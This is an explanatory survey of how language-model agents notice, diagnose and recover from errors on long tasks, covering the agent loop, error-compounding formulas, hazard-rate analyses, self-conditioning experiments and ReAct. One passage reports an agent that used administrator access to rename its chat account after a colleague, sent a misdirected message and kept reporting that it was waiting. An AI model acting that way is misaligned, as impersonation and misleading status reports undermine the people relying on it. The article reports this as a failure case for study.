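# Replanning, reflection and error recovery in language-model agents on long tasks

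## Agents, long tasks and the idea of a closed loop

A language-model agent is a large language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools may be a web browser, a database, a command line or an airline's booking system. Because the agent reads the result of each action before choosing the next, it has a chance to notice a mistake and change course. Researchers call this ability error recovery. They call it reflection when the model criticises its own work in writing to improve its next step or attempt, and replanning when it changes the rest of its plan based on what has happened so far. The ability matters most on long tasks, where an early mistake can affect many later steps before anyone looks at the result.

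### The loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. A program around it, the scaffold (often called a "harness"), makes it an agent by building its input, running its tool calls and scheduling any checks and retries. The scaffold's code can be quite short. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically just models using tools in a loop, based on feedback from their environment.

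Each round of the loop is called a step. The scaffold first assembles the context, which is the text the model receives. The context includes the goal, a description of the tools, and a record or summary of earlier steps. The model then writes some reasoning and names an action, such as a database query. The scaffold runs the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the context for the next step. The run ends when the model marks the task as finished or the run reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps. The full record of reasoning, actions and observations is called the trajectory.

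Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions by someone who cannot see the whole situation. At step t the environment is in a state Sₜ, and the agent gets only a partial view of it, Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ). It updates its memory:

Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

Here Zₜ₋₁ is the model's reasoning at the previous step and Eₜ₋₁ is the feedback from the previous action. The model produces new reasoning Zₜ from Mₜ and Oₜ, then an action Aₜ from Zₜ and Mₜ. The environment moves to Sₜ₊₁ and returns Eₜ. Because the model receives its own earlier conclusions, Zₜ₋₁, as input alongside the tool results, a false belief can persist into later steps.

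In what engineers call a closed loop, the result of each action can change the next one. A heater on a timer runs open loop, and adding a thermostat closes the loop. Language-model scaffolds lie at different points between the two. In the ReAct pattern, the model reasons before every action. In a plan-and-execute scaffold, the model writes a full plan and then carries it out, which is open loop unless the scaffold rechecks the plan along the way.

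Recovery by the scaffold is easily mistaken for recovery by the model. For example, if a web request times out and the scaffold resends it without reporting the failure to the model, the run recovers without the model's involvement. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test score for "an agent" always measures the model and scaffold together. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of 1,547 papers, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), reports that the scaffold is often what limits the length of task an agent can finish.

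### A wrong column at step 6

In an invented example, a small online shop asks an agent to move its order records from an old database table to a new one and then update the sales reports. The old table has two date columns, one for the day the customer ordered and one for the day the parcel shipped. The new table has a single date column, for the day of the order. At step 6 the agent copies the shipping date into it, and the database accepts the value because it is a valid date. At step 20 the agent counts the rows in both tables, finds that the numbers match and deletes the old table. At step 40 it runs a monthly report, and the total for December looks odd.

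To recover from here, the agent has to do five things. It has to *notice* the problem, but the odd total is only a hint, and a slow month could also explain it. It has to *find the cause*, which lies 34 steps back in a command that reported no error, while refunds or a bug in the report could explain the same total. It has to *choose a new course*, because finishing the reports, the next item on its plan, would spread the wrong dates further. It has to *undo the damage*. Before step 20, one more copy command would have been enough, but now the right dates survive only in a backup, if the shop keeps one, or in another system such as the payment provider's records, and the agent has to redo any report it has already built on the wrong dates. Finally, it has to *resume* with an accurate idea of which finished steps are still valid, even though its context still contains its own statement that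 the copy went fine.

An agent can manage some of these and not others. It can undo the damage by restoring last night's backup without diagnosing the error, but nothing then stops it from copying the same wrong column again. Or it may work out exactly what happened at step 6 but have nothing to restore from.

### Error, failure, recovery

The vocabulary comes from the engineering of dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) links the terms failure, error and fault in a chain. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. The paper adds that many errors never lead to a failure.

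For agents, an error is a wrong state of the task, the environment or the agent's beliefs. The shop's run contains two errors from step 6 onwards: the wrong dates in the table and the agent's belief that they are right. A failure occurs when the task ends without meeting its goal or constraints. At step 40, the run therefore contains errors but has not failed, and it will not fail if the agent corrects the dates before handing over its work. Recovery is the removal of an error, or of its effect on the task, before the run ends. The recovery rate is the share of errors from which the agent or its scaffold recovers. This rate is hard to measure because someone has to find the errors before counting them.

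A task's definition should include its constraints. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a task by its goal, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take and its budget. An agent that moved every order correctly but also published the customer list would fail the task because it violated a constraint, even though it reached the goal.

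A silent error produces no error message or other explicit signal. If the agent had misspelt the column's name at step 6, the database would have rejected the command and the mistake would probably have lasted one step. The agent got no such warning because the column it used was wrong but valid. A whole run can also fail silently. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a failed run as silent when it ends on a step that looks correct, and finds this in 83.5% of failed runs across software engineering and computer use. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome for the same reason. A flight-booking agent may end by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

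### What makes a task long

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. When the run ended 81 turns later, it was still reporting that it was waiting.

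The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, and the step count mostly reflects waiting. The run changed the outside world only twice, by renaming the account and misdirecting the message, and those changes matter more than the number of actions or the duration. Wang and colleagues distinguish the steps a task requires from the steps a run takes. Repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a long trajectory can be a symptom of error. Chen and colleagues define the horizon by the task alone, as the number of sequential decisions it needs. They distinguish it from how much text a model can read at once and from what a system remembers between sessions.

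Running time is another measure, and it depends on the speed of the model and its tools. Benchmarks differ in which measure they make long. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, a run can exceed 20 million tokens (word fragments) even though the decisions are simple, whereas RE-Bench sets time budgets of up to eight hours. Human working time is how long the task would take a person, regardless of how long the agent runs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses it to define an agent's "time horizon", which is the human working time of the tasks that the agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate, often 50%. An agent with a time horizon of eight hours does not necessarily run for eight hours, and the figure does not show how many errors it made and repaired.

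Wang and colleagues call a task "long-horizon" if its outcome depends on keeping track of state, on dependencies between steps, or on recovering from errors across repeated interactions. This is the most useful test for recovery. The shop's job qualifies, though it has only forty steps, because deleting the old table at step 20 is safe only if step 6 was correct.

### From Shakey to layered robots

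Roboticists met this problem around 1970. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, moved through rooms and pushed boxes. Its planner, STRIPS, represented the rooms as a list of logical statements. For each action, it stored what had to be true beforehand and what the action would change, and it searched for a sequence of actions that made the goal true in this model. The model did not always match the actual rooms. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, concluded that a robot must monitor how its plan is going when its software cannot fully model its surroundings.

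Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, showed how, with a program called PLANEX1. For every point in a plan of n actions, the program works out a "kernel", the set of statements that must be true there for the rest of the plan to succeed. It computes them backwards. The last kernel, Kₙ₊₁, holds the statements that establish the goal. Each earlier one is

Kᵢ = (what action i needs) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ minus what action i makes true)

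Before every action, PLANEX1 looks for a kernel that holds in the current model, starting from the last and working backward. If the last kernel holds, the task is done. If an earlier kernel Kᵢ holds, the robot performs action i. If none holds, the program calls STRIPS to find a short new plan that leads back to any of the kernels, then resumes the old plan from there. This rule lets the program skip steps that have become unnecessary, repeat steps that failed and replan.

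Fikes describes an anticipated scenario in which a robot must push three boxes together. The robot bumps into a box missing from its model, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. It then finds that the first box is already next to the second, so it skips that push. A door that the model lists as open turns out to be closed, and STRIPS plans a route through two other doors. The robot thus notices problems, changes course and resumes its task. But PLANEX1 tests its kernels against the model, so it catches only discrepancies that the robot has already recorded there after a bump or a photograph.

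Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, extended monitoring and replanning to a later planner, SIPE, but assumed that information about the world arrives already in logical form. But according to Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, the field until about 1985 worked almost entirely on planning and world models and treated execution as the easy part. Information flowed one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors. The world could change while the planner was still working, and one unexpected result could leave the robot carrying out its remaining steps in the wrong situation.

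In *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next*, Brooks (1987) argued that robots should do without plans. He held that plans help a robot's designer or observer but not the robot itself, which needs tight feedback loops between sensing and action. In one of his examples, a robot arm presses a tilted peg against a surface with a steady force. The peg slides until its corner drops into the hole, so no program needs its exact position. Brooks proposed building robots with and without plans to see which worked better.

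The robots without plans were fast and good at avoiding collisions but did less well on longer jobs. Herbert, the most ambitious of them, fetched soda cans from offices, and Gat found no record of it completing a retrieval without a flaw. Gat had designed one of the rival systems and so was not a neutral judge, but the diagnosis is fair to both sides. A planner gets into trouble when its stored picture of the world becomes inaccurate, while a robot with no stored picture depends on its sensors and loses track of a wall as soon as an echo fails to return.

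Around 1990, at least three groups independently arrived at the same compromise, in which three layers run at the same time. A fast controller reacts to the sensors and stores almost nothing about the past. A sequencer keeps track of what has happened and selects the next behaviour. A slow deliberator makes the plans. The division of labour was new, but replanning predated Brooks's work, since Shakey's software already did it in 1971. Gat also wanted the lowest layer to "fail cognizantly", meaning that designers should stop trying to build routines that never fail and instead build ones that always detect their own failure, so that the layers above can respond.

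*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for studying agents, and the shop's order table is one such environment. A language-model agent working there receives an observation after every action and can reason about it in ordinary language, whereas Shakey could not do both. But the agent usually lacks the kernels. In the shop example, nobody wrote down, in a form that a program could check before step 20, that the new column must hold the day of the order. A closed loop gives such an agent the opportunity to recover. Experiments are needed to show how often it does, at which of the five parts it breaks down, and how far better models, training or scaffolds can help.

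## How errors add up over many steps, and what recovery changes

If an agent gets 99 steps in 100 right and nothing repairs its mistakes, it will more likely than not have made one by step 69. The best-known form of this argument concerns text rather than actions. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued that models which write their answers one token at a time are "doomed", and LeCun (2024) repeated the argument in a talk at Harvard. The argument assumes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that no later token can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun accepted that training can reduce e but held that it cannot eliminate the problem.

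The algebra in LeCun's formula is sound, and the dispute is over whether an answer can recover after an error. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a reply published on a Stanford website, treats this as an empirical question and argues that if a model with recoverable errors fits real systems better, LeCun's formula doesn't describe them. A language model can write a wrong line of a proof and withdraw it two lines later. An agent has even more chances to correct itself, because the result of any action may reveal an error.

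### From step accuracy to horizon length

For an agent the natural unit is the step. Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that the agent gets a given step right. If p never changes, errors are independent and the agent corrects nothing, it gets through t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this round and asked how many steps H an agent can execute with a chosen probability s of making no error. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives H · ln(p) = ln(s), so

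H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. The same agent can take 22 steps with an 80% chance of making no errors, but only one step with a 99% chance.

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p). Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the horizon ten times as long. LeCun had used the same equation to reach a pessimistic conclusion, but Sinha and colleagues drew an optimistic one from it. On a single-step test, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point and looks like diminishing returns, but it lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693.

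### Adding a recovery rate

Now let the agent or its scaffold repair a share r of the errors before they do harm. A step costs the run only if the agent errs and the repair fails. That happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the horizon becomes

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

At 99% step accuracy, repairing half of the errors extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 138, and repairing 90% extends it to about 693.

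| Step accuracy | No recovery | Half of errors recovered | Nine in ten recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 14 steps | 69 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 138 steps | 693 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 1,386 steps | 6,931 steps |

In this model, recovering from 90% of errors helps exactly as much as making 90% fewer errors. A scaffold designer who cannot change the language model's accuracy could therefore gain a lot by adding checks.

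The formula overstates the benefit of recovery, though, because it assumes that repair is instant and requires no extra work. In the shop's database job, the error at step 6 was not discovered until step 40. Repairing it could mean redoing much of the work in between, and an agent with 99% step accuracy has only about a 71% chance of completing 34 steps without an error. The formula also assumes that one error does not make the next more likely. In one respect it understates the chance of success, because it counts every unrepaired error as fatal when many are harmless.

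An agent cannot deliberately repair an error it has not noticed, so without luck or an outside check, r cannot exceed the share of errors the agent notices. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with faults planted in tools, in which agents reported the fault 91% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error message, but only 59% of the time when it returned a believable false value. If those rates are upper limits on r, step accuracy is 99%, and the agent repairs every error it notices, the 50% horizon is at most about 770 steps when every error produces a message and about 169 when every error produces a believable false value. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* similarly argues that long tasks fail more because agents cannot see their errors than because they err often. It calls its recovery data directional because they come from smaller samples.

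How long an error goes unnoticed also matters, because it can do damage while the agent keeps working. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about 60% survive.

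These numbers are illustrative. In the model, recovery depends on whether repair or damage comes first. Repair comes first with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or 0.83. Putting r = 0.83 into the simple formula gives nearly the same survival, 61%. If the agent has only a 1% chance per step of finding the error, repair comes first one time in six.

### What the shape of the success curve can show

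Real tasks rarely come with a count of steps and errors. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, worked from METR's time-horizon data instead. Ord's model borrows the idea of a hazard from survival analysis. Here it means the chance of failing in the next minute of human working time, given no failure so far. If the hazard is constant, success decays exponentially like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% time horizon T₅₀ is the agent's half-life:

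S(t) = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

S(t) has the same form as pᵗ, with time measured in minutes instead of steps. Solving S(t) = 0.8 gives t = T₅₀ × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32 × T₅₀, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, which is consistent with 0.8³ = 0.512. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

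The measured gap is somewhat wider. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Ord still judged the exponential a good enough fit and took it as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. In the same data, human success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time at twelve hours, where a constant hazard would predict about 0.4%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the curve mixes people of different ability.

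A constant hazard is weaker evidence of poor recovery than it seems. If p and r stay the same throughout a task, so does the hazard, (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that repairs nine errors in ten therefore has an exponential success curve, just like one that repairs none, but with a half-life ten times as long. A hazard that fell during a task would be stronger evidence about recovery, because it would mean that an agent deep into its work is less likely to fail in the next minute than one just starting. This could happen because accumulated results and tests make errors easier to catch, but it could also happen because the hardest decisions come first.

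In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant hazard after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), in which k = 1 means a constant hazard and k below 1 a falling one. He found k below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is between a sixth and a seventh of the 50% horizon. The choice of curve matters a great deal at higher reliability. The Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's own curve implies, and the data do not clearly favour either curve.

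But the hazard can appear to fall across a set of tasks even when it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 probability of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 0.5 probability of surviving each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard, the agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The apparent loss per hour drops from 30% to 24% and then to 19%, even though the agent never recovers from an error.

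In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that a success curve like METR's can appear to have a falling hazard throughout even if the hazard is constant in every task, or rising in every task. Ord had raised the general possibility in a footnote in 2025. Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these cases. In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard and, under assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, some evidence of a rising one. Because the success curve alone cannot show how well agents recover, measuring recovery requires controlling what happened earlier in the run.

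### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to test execution separately from knowledge and planning. They gave a model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The model didn't have to recall the numbers or plan which ones to add, because the dictionary and the words provided that information. The study tested two open model families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), and required the models to answer directly without writing out any reasoning.

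All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer. Models were almost flawless at looking up numbers alone and at adding pairs of numbers alone, but they had trouble doing both while keeping a total up to date.

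Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline was not just an early error carried forward. To test whether the decline might have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still below its starting level, which length can explain. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, although the length of the history stayed the same. They call this "self-conditioning": a model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. They suggest that this happens because training teaches a model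 to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error.

Increasing model size removed the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but they still got worse as the number of injected errors increased. An agent can correct a wrong value in a database while the record of the mistake stays in its context. If that record lowers p for the remaining steps, the correction helps less than the recovery formula predicts.

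With thinking switched on, however, the Qwen3 models kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train thinking models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, and this training may reward getting the task right over continuing the text. Or the scaffold may help by deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, so that the model starts each turn afresh. Earlier errors still lowered the accuracy of the Gemma3 models, even when prompted to reason step by step.

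Deleting history helped the non-thinking models too. Gemma3-12B kept going for longer when it was given only its most recent turns, and it did better the fewer turns it was given. This works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs, so it may not work on tasks that depend on older history. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first and then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

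Written reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single turn. Without it, no model could reliably add more than about six numbers. When models did reason in writing, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions.

Adding numbers from a dictionary is very different from agentic work, where there are many possible actions and often several good plans. A run also counts as failed at its first wrong total, even if the model later returns to the right one, so these horizons leave out recovery, which might extend them. To look for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA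 (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). Reading the failures cannot separate self-conditioning from difficulty, since an agent may repeat a mistake because it never knew the right move.

### Later experiments

The closest follow-up uses the same Qwen3 family. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter model, with thinking turned off, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered a single line of its history to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and did not correct it. When a reminder of the true count came before every later record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. In this test, the model recovered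 only with outside information, which came from an experimenter who already knew the answer.

The evidence for newer and stronger models comes from conversations and reasoning problems rather than long runs. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into the context of ten models, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. Even GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 38% of their performance in mathematics and 40% in coding. In smaller models, the loss grew as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Nobody told the models that the earlier answers were wrong, whereas an agent would often learn of such mistakes from its tools' output.

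*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether thinking generally protects models from the effects of earlier errors. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues showed 11 reasoning models a wrong draft solution and asked them to check it before solving the problem themselves. On hard problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%. Those losses are modest, and there were only 13 problems. Qwen3-32B, from the family that had seemed immune in the running-sum task, fell from 54.8% to 31.3%. The results may conflict because Sinha and colleagues left only wrong totals in the history, while a draft contains a whole line of faulty reasoning for the model to follow. Labelling the draft as incorrect did not restore the lost accuracy. An agent that keeps failed attempts in its context may therefore perform worse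 even after it has identified them as failures.

Removing history can also hurt performance. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on synthetic tasks such as updating account balances and found that success fell faster with task length when the scaffold shortened the context. Unlike in the running-sum task, the models probably lost notes and intermediate reasoning that they still needed. Step accuracy also fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. Self-conditioning could explain this drop, but so could errors carrying forward, because one wrong balance can make every later balance wrong.

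Evidence on whether errors cluster in realistic work is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have solved 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it solved 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to agents that persist in a mistake. Yet average success across all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the 34% the same calculation gives.

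*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) controls better for difficulty because it compares repeated runs by the same model on the same task. It uses about 7,000 runs by 22 frontier models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 realistic tool-use tasks, and measures deviations from the path that successful runs usually take. After a tool call that left this path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to leave it too. Some deviations may have been legitimate alternative routes, so this figure is only a rough guide to how errors persist.

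## Reasoning and acting in turn

Most language-model agents run a loop that goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". Researchers had mostly studied the two separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model wrote out its reasoning without looking anything up, while other systems had models act without written reasoning. Yao and colleagues let a model switch between the two, so that it could think about each result before acting again. A later survey, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), describes ReAct as the canonical control loop for agents that rely on prompting.

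### Thought, action, observation

An agent normally chooses from a set A of actions, such as opening a cabinet or searching Wikipedia. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. An action from L, called a thought, only extends the context from cₜ to cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), where later steps can use it. It does not change the environment or return an observation. The agent can use a thought to split the goal into parts, pick out a fact from an observation, record progress or change the plan after a surprise.

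Yao and colleagues got their main model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, to work this way without further training. They put a few solved examples, with thoughts written by people, at the start of its context, and PaLM continued in the same format. It wrote a thought before every action when answering questions, but on longer household tasks it chose when to write one.

Those household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and moves objects in a simulated home. In the trace below, the agent has to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The trace simplifies an example from *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) and adds the last action.

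| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| A spray bottle is likely to be in a cabinet. | Open cabinet 2 | The cabinet contains a candle and a spray bottle. |
| I have the bottle, so I can put it on the toilet. | Put the bottle on the toilet | Nothing happens. |
| Nothing happened because I am not holding the bottle. | Take the bottle from cabinet 2 | The agent now holds the bottle. |

In the second row, the agent wrongly believes that it has the bottle. The game's reply doesn't include a reason for the failure, so an agent that knew only that the command had failed might repeat it. In its third thought, the agent works out what went wrong and chooses its next action accordingly. This correction depends on the game rejecting the command, which the database in the shop example did not do.

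### Feedback without reasoning

Three months before ReAct, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) fed the results of a robot's actions back to the language model that chose them. It built on SayCan, in which a language model chooses a robot's next skill, such as picking up an object, but gets no feedback on whether the last one worked. *Inner Monologue* added plain-text feedback from an image classifier, which reported whether each skill had succeeded, and from a person, who listed the objects in view.

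In 120 trials in an office kitchen, SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks. Success reports raised this to 48.7%, and adding the object lists raised it to 60.4%. Feedback helped most when people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. In those trials, SayCan completed 12.5% of the simple manipulation tasks and none of the others, while the robot with both kinds of feedback completed between 33% and 75%, depending on the type of task. In a smaller tabletop experiment, the success rate rose from 20% to 90%.

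The robot's ability to recover depended on the accuracy of its reports. False reports of failure led to needless retries, and false reports of success hid real failures from the planner. Despite accurate feedback, the planner sometimes chose skills involving objects that were not there.

To test whether reasoning adds anything to feedback from the environment, Yao and colleagues wrote ALFWorld prompts that imitated the robot system Inner Monologue. The thoughts in these prompts described only the current state and what remained to be done. PaLM solved 53% of the games with the best of these prompts and 71% with the best ReAct prompt. The restricted agent often misjudged whether it had finished a subgoal. Yao and colleagues did not test Inner Monologue itself.

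### What ReAct gained and where it failed

The main comparison removed either the thoughts or the actions from the examples. It covered ALFWorld, the shopping site WebShop, HotpotQA (questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia articles) and FEVER (factual claims to check).

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 45% | 30.1% | 25.7% | 58.9% |
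| Reasoning alone | – | – | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| ReAct | 71% | 40.0% | 27.4% | 60.9% |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts. ReAct averaged 57% across the six, and even its worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best prompt for acting alone. Without thoughts, the agent failed to break goals down or lost track of the state of the house. But on HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than a model that reasoned from memory. ReAct's search tool was deliberately weak, returning only the first five sentences of an article.

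Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA answers from each method to see why runs failed. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful, and most of the rest were right answers worded differently from the reference answer.

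In one frequent reasoning error specific to ReAct, the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because their decoding method always picked the most likely next token, but they did not test this. Self-conditioning, which Sinha and colleagues later found, could produce the same pattern.

The scaffold could recover some of these runs. If ReAct had not answered a HotpotQA question within seven steps, the scaffold switched to a majority vote among 21 answers that the model had generated by reasoning without tools. This combination scored 35.1%, better than either method alone. The step limit triggered the switch, without the model detecting that it was stuck.

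Newer agents seem less prone to such loops. *Agent-Diff* (2026) examined 3,625 runs in which agents working with business software visibly tried to recover from a problem. The agents looked up a correct value in 79.8% of these runs and retried the same action in only 12.1%.

### The objection about examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that ReAct's gains had little to do with reasoning. ALFWorld has six types of task, and ReAct's prompts always contained two solved games of the same type as the new game, so the model might simply be copying their pattern. Verma and colleagues tested this on four models by changing only the examples.

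When both examples came from a different type of task, the success rate fell to between 0% and 6.6%, although all the types share a simulated world and many actions. Replacing the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6%. GPT-3.5-Instruct's fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to place one object and the task was to place two.

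The content of the thoughts seemed to matter much less. GPT-4 solved 23.3% of the games with ordinary ReAct examples and 36.6% when the thoughts in the examples contained only a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. It solved 43.3% when all the thoughts in each example came at the beginning. The 2025 journal version by Bhambri and colleagues added a comparison with acting alone, in which a GPT-4 model solved 70.0% of the games without thoughts and 26.7% with them.

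The evidence that the prompts depended on closely matching examples is strong, but the evidence that the thoughts didn't help is more mixed. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the models at ReAct, solved 56.6% of games with it, 43.3% by acting alone and 30% with the stock phrase. GPT-4 and Claude each played only 60 games. The tests also partly measured whether models followed the required format. GPT-4o scored zero in ALFWorld under every condition because it wrote justifications where the game expected commands.

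Putting all the thoughts at the start also suits ALFWorld unusually well, because nothing in the house changes unless the agent changes it. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that the approach would not work in an environment that changes by itself. The experiments cast doubt on the value of writing thoughts between actions, but they did not test whether an agent can do without observations, because the model still received one after every action.

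### Models trained to think between actions

Current agents usually learn the loop through training rather than from two examples in a prompt. In Yao and colleagues' earlier experiments with smaller PaLM models, ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA when the models were only prompted, but the best after fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the same idea on a larger scale. The Chinese company MiniMax fine-tuned its model on trajectories that mix thinking with actions and observations, then continued with reinforcement learning.

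A model trained in this way does not need a solved example of the same type in its context, so the collapse that Verma and colleagues produced does not carry over directly. The model may still do better on tasks that resemble its training data, which would be a related weakness. Training in reasoning alone does not teach a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), Qwen3 reasoning models with access to Python made almost no tool calls in 400 runs until further training taught them to combine reasoning with tool use.

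Newer experiments also test whether actions depend on what the thoughts contain. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it wrote its own reasoning, but it did in 43 of 114 pairs when the experimenters inserted reasoning written for the unlocked version.

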